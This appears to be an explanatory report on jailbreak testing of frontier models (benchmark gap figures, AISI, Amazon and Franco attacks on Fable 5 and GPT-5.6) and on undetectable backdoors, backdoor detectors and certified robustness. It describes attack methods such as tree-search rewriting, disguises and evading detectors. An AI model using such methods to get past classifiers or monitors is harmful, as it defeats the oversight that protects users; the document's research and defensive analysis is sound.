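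Each attack belongs to exactly one of the 17 categories, according to its main mechanism. This makes coverage easy to count and stops two teams from classifying the same attack differently, but it hides combinations. A FAR.AI variant that uses a role, an encoding and a claim of authority would be classified under only one of these, although it might work only because it has all three.

The benchmark uses 12 known attacks, with at least one from each category. MLCommons keeps their identities secret so that developers can't train against them. MLCommons had to drop one attack from the results because of a problem with the scorer, which left the category "content framing and deception" with no result.

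Maple and colleagues tested eight models with published parameters on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every request twice over, once in plain form and once disguised by the attacks. They call the difference the resilience gap:

gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was widest for the requests that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, and those about weapons of mass destruction and similar threats from 3.7% to 17.9%. (The first figure in each pair rests on very few answers. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.6% is three answers out of 192.)

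The average gap also differed sharply by model size. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have been about zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues treat this as preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate and tune the attacks, which may have exaggerated its gap.

### Error rates that don't fit the results

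The benchmark's scorer errs in the opposite direction from FAR.AI's. Compared with human labels, it marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. MLCommons tuned it this way because it considers missing an unsafe answer worse than flagging a safe one.

These rates can't hold for the benchmark itself. If the scorer flagged 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would record at least 37.9% as unsafe even for a model that never gave an unsafe answer, but it recorded 18.65%. The scorer must therefore have flagged safe answers far less often in the benchmark than in the trial, which used different requests and a different set of models.

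This is reassuring about false alarms, but it means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. The number of missed dangers in the benchmark could also have been higher or lower. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They hope comparing models will cancel out some of the error, but accept that the error may vary with the model and the attack.

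### Why some models looked safer under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, even though the disguises were meant to draw out more. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations but can't yet tell which is right.

A model may fail to understand the disguised request. If it can't decode a cipher, it will reply with something irrelevant, which the scorer correctly marks as safe. Encoding was one of the less effective categories in the benchmark, producing unsafe answers only slightly more often than plain requests did. Earlier research found that such attacks fail on weak models and start to work once a model is capable enough to follow them, unless its safety training covers requests in that form. An attack that fails for this reason could therefore work on the next version of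 the model.

Alternatively, the model may understand the request and give the harmful answer in the same disguise, and the scorer may fail to read it. In that case, the attack has worked and the null result is wrong.

The model may also recognise the jailbreak and refuse because of its form, whatever the request inside it. This defends against jailbreaks that look familiar. It would do much less against jailbreaks in an unfamiliar form, and it could make the model refuse harmless requests that use an unusual format.

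The way MLCommons chose the requests may have contributed. It kept only requests that, undisguised, had already drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models. Some were therefore worded in a way that worked, and disguising them could make them less effective.

Testers could separate several of these explanations by putting harmless questions into the same disguises. If a model answers them correctly, it understands the disguise and doesn't refuse because of it, so its refusals of harmful requests are probably about the harm. If it answers with nonsense, it hasn't understood the disguise, and if it refuses, it is refusing because of the disguise. MLCommons says it may test for such refusals of harmless questions in future. To check for misread answers, people would instead need to decode a sample of those the scorer marked as safe.

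## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 under different testers, summer 2026

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Several other teams attacked the same models in 2026, and some succeeded. Comparing the results helps show what a search like FAR.AI's can miss and how much the findings depend on each team's definition of success.

### What Anthropic reported at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Only a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and other topics. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually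 answers instead.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safeguard against hacking follows the two-stage design of Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage reads the model's internal activity. When Anthropic asked Fable 5 to write exploits for known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic did not try to get around the safeguards in this test.

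Anthropic's launch announcement also described tests by people who tried to jailbreak Fable 5. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red teams found none that worked on long agentic tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. Another partner sent single harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

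SC Media reports that within a few hours AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, AISI could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row with software tools, but never got it to complete a long attack. Someone who read only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak would probably not guess that AISI had got this far.

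### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

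The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak the model, but the company had received only verbal evidence of this. It objected that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

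The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This description comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

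This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique, which Anthropic had described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The same request about a different codebase might uncover vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find, and rerunning the original cases on other models would not show whether it does.

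Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

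The 99% figure comes from testing a known attack against a classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop it. The classifier worked against that attack, but an attacker who changes the technique may succeed more often.

### What counts as a minor jailbreak

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and also many that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in this margin, or sometimes to one that could serve either attack or defence. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of it. As of June 30, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

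Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin should let fewer dangerous requests through, but more harmless answers also count as bypasses. The number of reported jailbreaks could rise even as the model becomes safer.

The exploit is the hardest part of Amazon's report to call minor. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. Anthropic classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, but it classifies developing exploits as high-risk and expects Fable 5 to block such work. The argument that this exploit was harmless depends on the fact that weaker models could write it too.

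The same post proposes a severity scale that gives the lowest overall rating to any jailbreak that lets an attacker do no more than existing tools allow, however easy the jailbreak is to use. A jailbreak's severity can therefore change even if the model and the attack stay the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, before any tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

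False claims of success are also possible. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic decided that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 at all, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. (Since Opus 4.8 answers many blocked requests, a tester can credit the wrong model with an answer.)

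Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. This is another null result, and how much it shows depends on how the review worked, because a jailbreak that fools the classifiers may also be hard to spot in a later review.

### The Italian study

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in Turin, tested Fable 5 on a much wider range of harms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the tests, which used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from ransomware and child exploitation to copyright infringement and financial advice. An uncensored open-weight model with black-box access to the target wrote most of the attacks.

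Franco used four kinds of attack on Fable 5 and later repeated two of them on its successor, Fable 5.1:

| Attack | How it works | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | Applies one of six set changes, such as an encoding or a role-play template | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| Persuasion | Rewrites the request once, for instance with a claim of authority | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
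| Repeated rewriting | Revises the prompt after each refusal | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Tree search | Tries several rewrites, keeps the most promising and revises them, for up to three rounds | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

(A software bug stopped the repeated rewriting partway through, so its 4.70% covers only about half of the subcategories of harm.)

The two success rates have different denominators. Each request counts six times for the fixed disguises, once per disguise, but a whole tree search counts once, even though it may send many prompts. Tree search's success rate per attempt was 139 times that of the fixed disguises. The gap per request is smaller. Even if the 17 successes with fixed disguises were all on different requests, the disguises worked on 0.22% of requests, and tree search's rate of 5.02% is still 23 times as high.

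The adaptation that Franco credits for the gap can't fully explain it. About half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 succeeded in the first round, before the attacker had any refusals to learn from. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having a language model write several new prompts for each request, which a tester could do without adapting to the target.

### Five judges and three definitions of success

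A scoring model first flagged the answers that looked harmful. Five other models, each from a different company, then judged every flagged answer, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them called it harmful. This guarded against a single lenient judge, but the panel never saw harmful answers that the scoring model had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

The judges differed greatly in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers from all the models, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. An answer needed four votes to count, so it usually needed the votes of all four other judges. The number of votes required also has a large effect on the result. For tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5's rate was 2.72% with four votes required, but would have been 4.45% with one and 0.82% with five.

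Franco read a sample of unanimous successes from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began like refusals. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user still gets the list. It might rate much lower on Anthropic's scale, since people can find such lists elsewhere.

The 393 successes are consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Tree search generates new prompts for each request, and the study counts a success if any of them works. It doesn't measure whether one prompt would work on many requests. A model could comply with 5% of requests, each in response to a different prompt, and have no universal jailbreak.

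The study also covers different harms. Roughly 730 cybersecurity requests produced only four of the 393 successes, while 76 successes involved child safety and 94 were in a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded for 83 of the same cybersecurity requests, about 20 times as many as for Fable 5. This independently supports Anthropic's view that it had made Fable 5 much harder to misuse for hacking, at least with this kind of attack.

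It is less clear which part of the system resisted the attacks. Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, and an empty reply could come from a classifier or from the model itself. Franco cautions that the study did not model the full safeguards of a finished product, such as output filters and monitoring.

Among the tree searches that got a reply, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco therefore thinks that Fable 5 resisted tree search mainly by declining to engage. This may be right, but the two models replied to different sets of requests. If Fable 5 didn't reply to the most dangerous ones, the requests it did answer were milder, and the similar percentages don't show that the models are equally easy to break. Declining to reply also counts as a defence, because the attack still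 fails.

### Why the newer Fable did worse

Tree-search and persuasion attacks combined succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, three times the rate for Fable 5. The success rate rose most for persuasion, by a factor of 18. A single rewrite without retries worked almost as often as a full tree search.

Part of the increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco replaced the model that wrote the attacks with a newer one between the two rounds of testing. For tree search, the model that scored answers during the attack also changed. Franco gives several reasons to think that Fable 5.1 itself is weaker. The two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should also have improved every attack by about the same amount, but tree search improved far less than persuasion, and on child safety it did only about half as well as before.

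A better attacker may not help equally with every method. In tree search, a poor writer gets more tries and can learn from failures. Persuasion depends on one piece of writing, so a better writer might make much more difference there. Franco also writes that the gap in tree search disappears entirely among the attempts that got a reply, but the study's own results put the rates at 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco claims only that there was a decline, and its size will remain uncertain until someone attacks Fable 5 again with the newer model.

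### OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a month after Fable 5, in three sizes, the largest called Sol. Before the release, OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the best jailbreak these searches found.

The test used CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none.

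This is a more demanding measure than grading written answers, because the attacker has to get the model to do real work over hundreds of steps. But the final 0%, like Anthropic's 99%, comes from retesting an attack that the developer had just learned to stop.

Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch. AISI tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak as AISI reported it, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

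AISI's six-hour jailbreak of the previous model, GPT-5.5, worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including ones that took an agent several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### How much did privileged access matter?

OpenAI points out that AISI had information a real attacker would lack. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. This let AISI learn why an attempt had failed and adjust the next one, while someone using the ordinary product might learn only that it had failed.

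This probably saved AISI a lot of time. AISI took months to develop an attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with black-box access. The comparison is rough because the systems are different, but it fits OpenAI's argument that most attackers would need longer.

But OpenAI could give its own searches at least as much access as it gave AISI, so access can't easily explain why AISI kept finding jailbreaks after OpenAI's searches and repairs. AISI's testers may have had better ideas, or people may still do better than automated search at this kind of attack. Perhaps any capable new team would have found something. The system card doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

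Privileged access also matters less once a jailbreak leaks, since people who copy it don't need to know anything about the monitor.

### Comparing the searches

The main tests differed in nearly every respect:

| Tester | Access | Attack | What counted as success | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Model with safeguards | Outside testers | Universal jailbreak | Fable 5, before launch | None in over 1,000 hours |
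| AISI | Early access | Experts | Harmful answers, then harmful actions by an agent | Fable 5, launch version | Answers in hours; several steps in about two days; no complete long task |
| Amazon | Model with safeguards | One prompting technique | Help that the safeguards should block | Fable 5, June 2026 | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit |
| Franco | Black-box | Fixed disguises | Four of five judges call the answer harmful | Fable 5 | 0.04% of attempts |
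| Franco | Black-box | Tree search | Four of five judges call the answer harmful | Fable 5 | 5.02% of requests |
| Franco | Black-box | Tree search, with a newer attacker | Four of five judges call the answer harmful | Fable 5.1 | 8.75% of requests |
| OpenAI | Its own system | Automated search | Share of CyberGym tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol, before launch | 10.0%, then 0% after repairs |
| AISI | Monitor's reasoning, policy and live labels | Experts | Universal jailbreak for hacking | GPT-5.6, several rounds | Found in every round, often within hours |
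| AISI | OpenAI's list of test requests | Experts | Works on every request in the list | GPT-5.5 | Found in six hours |

The results for Fable 5 appear to conflict mostly because the testers defined success differently. Anthropic's bounty was for one jailbreak that worked broadly, Amazon's researchers found a narrow one, and Franco counted each request separately, so all three results can be correct. Anthropic and the government disagreed largely about whether a narrow bypass was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

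The kind of attack also matters, and the evidence for this is cleaner. Franco tried fixed disguises and tree search on the same model, with the same requests and the same panel, so the large difference in results must come mainly from the attacks, including the number of prompts each allowed.

AISI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are much harder to compare because the test conditions differed. AISI got further with GPT-5.6, often in less time, but it also had several rounds of testing and live feedback from the classifiers. With Fable 5, it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks for agents. The figures don't show whether the gap comes from stronger safeguards on Fable 5 or from these conditions. In a statement quoted by SC Media, AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards.

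The same problem affects FAR.AI's null result for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used static attacks from a fixed list, while AISI's experts could respond to what the classifiers did. But FAR.AI also tested the model in July, and OpenAI had worked to block AISI's known jailbreaks before the launch. FAR.AI probably missed something, since AISI had found jailbreaks and expected similar ones to remain. This isn't certain, because the two teams may have attacked different versions of the safeguards.

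None of the tests in the table covers the companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.1's results are a reason not to assume that a new model is at least as hard to jailbreak as the one it replaces. AISI's access has also become less certain. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, before release, as the Financial Times first reported (recounted in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI could still find weaknesses in a later test, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

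## Backdoors that tests cannot find and certificates that replace tests

The teams that attacked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could only guess how likely their searches were to find a working attack. Mathematical proof removes most of this guesswork in two special cases. In the first, someone who trains a model can plant certain backdoors that no practical test has a real chance of finding, so a failed search is almost no evidence that they are absent. In the second, a developer can prove that no attack of a certain class will work, so nobody needs to search for one.

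### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells a "profile-cleaning" service. Its customers learn which small details of their application to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and the model then approves the loan. The bank tests the model on past applications and sees nothing wrong.

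The simplest backdoor in the paper works like a combination lock. Suppose each application is a long list of positive and negative numbers. The company divides the list into 128 groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each. The backdoor opens when every group's count of positive numbers is odd or even as chosen. A customer who knows the combination can open it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

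A tester who doesn't know the combination has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of opening the backdoor with any one input. Even if the tester tried a billion inputs per second for ten billion years, the chance of having opened it would be about one in a trillion. The detection probability is practically zero, so a null result should not make the bank any more confident in the model.

Anyone who examines the model's parameters can read this lock's combination, and someone who sees enough cleaned applications could also work it out. A digital signature, which uses two matching keys, solves both problems. The holder of the private key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can use the public key to forge one in a practical amount of time. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid,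 the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it behaves like the original model.

The model contains only the public key. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model differs from the original, so no efficient test can find one, even if it adapts to the model's answers. The construction works for any classifier. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

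Goldwasser and colleagues define "undetectable" by comparing a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. A test may look for anything at all, and ends by either flagging the model or clearing it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time, the difference

|Pr(test flags backdoored model) − Pr(test flags honest model)|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any similar fraction as n grows, where n is a security setting such as the length of the signature.

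The definition compares two probabilities because a test that flagged every model would catch every backdoor but still be useless. If a backdoor is undetectable, a null result is almost equally likely with or without it.

The signature construction meets this definition only for black-box tests. Someone who can read the parameters may notice that the model contains a signature checker, and there is no legitimate reason to put one in a loan model. They still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor, but they could refuse to use the model.

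### When the tester can read every parameter

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that testers cannot detect even with white-box access, though only in much simpler models. One of these models is a network with a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The trainer draws these weights at random and trains only the final layer.

The trainer plants the backdoor by drawing the weights from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. To tell the backdoored weights from ordinary ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. A similar backdoor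 for another kind of one-layer network relies on a different assumption, that a faint pattern in random data is hard to find.

The company can use exactly the data and algorithm that the bank prescribes and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The bank could therefore receive a valid proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, yet get a backdoored model. It would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

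An undetectable backdoor may not be worth much to its owner. In the cosine network, the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract the first version from the second and reuse the difference. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool this model even better than the backdoor does.

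Their own backdoor works in networks with many layers. It requires a first layer that uses a fixed random matrix to compress n inputs into m numbers, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers. The trainer secretly knows a vector z such that the different inputs x and x + z produce nearly the same output. Someone could use such a pair to make a system mistake one thing for another.

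Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell the backdoored models from honest ones. Ignoring smaller factors, the tester's probability of flagging a backdoored model differs from its probability of flagging an honest one by at most about √(m/n). If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this limit is 0.1, so a tester guessing whether a model is honest would be right at most about 55% of the time.

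Honest models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a practical amount of time. The dishonest trainer has arranged to know such a pair in their own model. Almost the only difference between the two models is therefore what the trainer knows, and nobody can discover that by inspecting the parameters.

### Could someone do this to a chatbot?

None of these white-box constructions applies to an ordinary language model. Researchers have extended the idea to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this obfuscation remains impractical. Another group built cryptography into a transformer, the usual design for language models, so that even someone with the parameters can't trigger the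 backdoor without the key. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this doesn't hide the backdoor from a white-box tester.

An attacker also needs a lot of control over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the training data, using a secret rule to decide which examples get a malicious answer. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model by poisoning the data.

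Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result is useful to a defender who has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack. A tester with no reason to suspect a backdoor lacks such examples. The proof concerns reconstructing the attacker's rule and gives no method for noticing that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't make a null result more informative.

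### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The researcher Or Zamir, who helped develop the 2022 constructions, suggests removing possible backdoors without first checking for them, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

A little extra training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but no longer changes under further training by gradient descent, the usual method. They suggested instead adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This can stop a trigger from working if it makes only small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

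Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use an older idea, from the 1980s, for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answers follow a rule for which

f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r)

whatever r is. (The arithmetic works with remainders, like hours on a clock, so that when r is random, x − r is equally random.) A model gets 85% of inputs right, and an attacker has made sure that x is among the rest. The defender picks a random r, asks the model about r and x − r, and adds the answers. Each question is a random input with a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so both answers are right at least 70% of the time. If the defender repeats this with 25 random values of r and takes the most common total, the chance of a wrong result is below 2%.

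The attacker can't prepare for these questions without knowing r. The defender gets the right answer for x and never finds out whether the model had a backdoor.

The proofs in the 2024 paper cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and some simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model beyond its accuracy, which the defender can test, but they assume a lot about the task. It's hard to see an equivalent for a chatbot, since nobody knows how to split a request for legal advice into two random requests whose answers add up to the right one.

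A defender could also wait until a suspicious input arrives and then check it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker must make the model fail on a randomly chosen trigger while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender makes several predictions of the correct answer to the suspicious input, using the model's answers to other inputs. If most of these predictions disagree with the model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

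With unlimited computing power, the lowest failure rate a defender can achieve is roughly proportional to ε × V. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs to which its models can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If V is 1,000 and the trigger affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, give or take a constant factor. Large neural networks have an enormous V, so the guarantee is much weaker for them. When computing power is limited to realistic levels, an attacker who can obfuscate the model can defeat every efficient defence of this kind for programs in general.

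### How well detectors work on language models

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models come from poisoned training data and don't use cryptography. Detectors find some of them.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop such detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible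 inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a particular phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's own output. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they found that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the trigger may appear in text that the model generates freely. Their scanner collects repeated phrases from this text and checks which ones produce unusual patterns inside the model. Whoever runs it doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

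The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases.

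*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked whether free generation would reveal a vaguer trigger. Its backdoor fires when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated, only one related to the trigger. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

Vague triggers can be easier for testers to find, though. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of backdoored models for testing detectors, includes one whose triggers all express a single concept. That model learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general, not only to the phrases used in training, so a tester could set off the backdoor without guessing an exact phrase. But finding an input that produces bad behaviour doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor, because some inputs work as jailbreaks on clean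 models too. TrojAI's researchers also found that models can accidentally learn exploitable shortcuts from their training data.

Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with this knowledge and searched for the concept behind the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

How well a detector works can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads a model's parameters without running the model, and ranks every token by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. On 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. But an attacker who knows about the scan can plant the backdoor without changing the layers the scan reads, then make other changes to those layers. Against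 this attacker, the scan failed on all 16 models. In eight of them, these changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked every time.

With so few models, the 95% limits only put the scan's chance of identifying part of the trigger above 81% for attackers who ignore the scan and below 17% for those who plan around it. A user who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect can't treat either figure as the detection probability.

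A backdoor may be easier to notice as it fires. One part of TrojAI trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of 40 backdoored language models. The probes scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.998 on backdoors trained to give the malicious text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. The probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger, so these scores don't show how well testers would do without the trigger.

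In other experiments, probes trained without any examples of the trigger scored above 0.99. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that this result may not hold for other models or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

### Randomized smoothing: a proof that covers every small change

A defender who can prove that small changes to an input never alter a classifier's answer doesn't need to estimate how likely a search would be to find one that does. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to prove this for an image classifier of any size or design.

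The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and classifies them all. The answer is the class that comes up most often. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The answer then stays the same for every change to the original image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

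Here σ is the strength of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,300 out of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". With 99.9% confidence, the probability of "dog" is at least 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for any other class. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28,

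R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

No change to the image with an L2 norm below 0.64 can make the classifier answer anything but "dog". An attacker could alter one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 16 levels each, and the answer would stay the same. The guarantee covers every attack that stays below this limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

Random samples are a better guide here than they usually are to an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately, because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has finished. The attacker can only shift the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift leaves most of the cloud where it was. Cohen and colleagues worked out the classifier for which a shift does the most damage. In the example, a shift of 0.5 could reduce the probability of "dog" from 90% to 61% at worst, and only a shift of at least 0.64 could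 reduce it to 50%.

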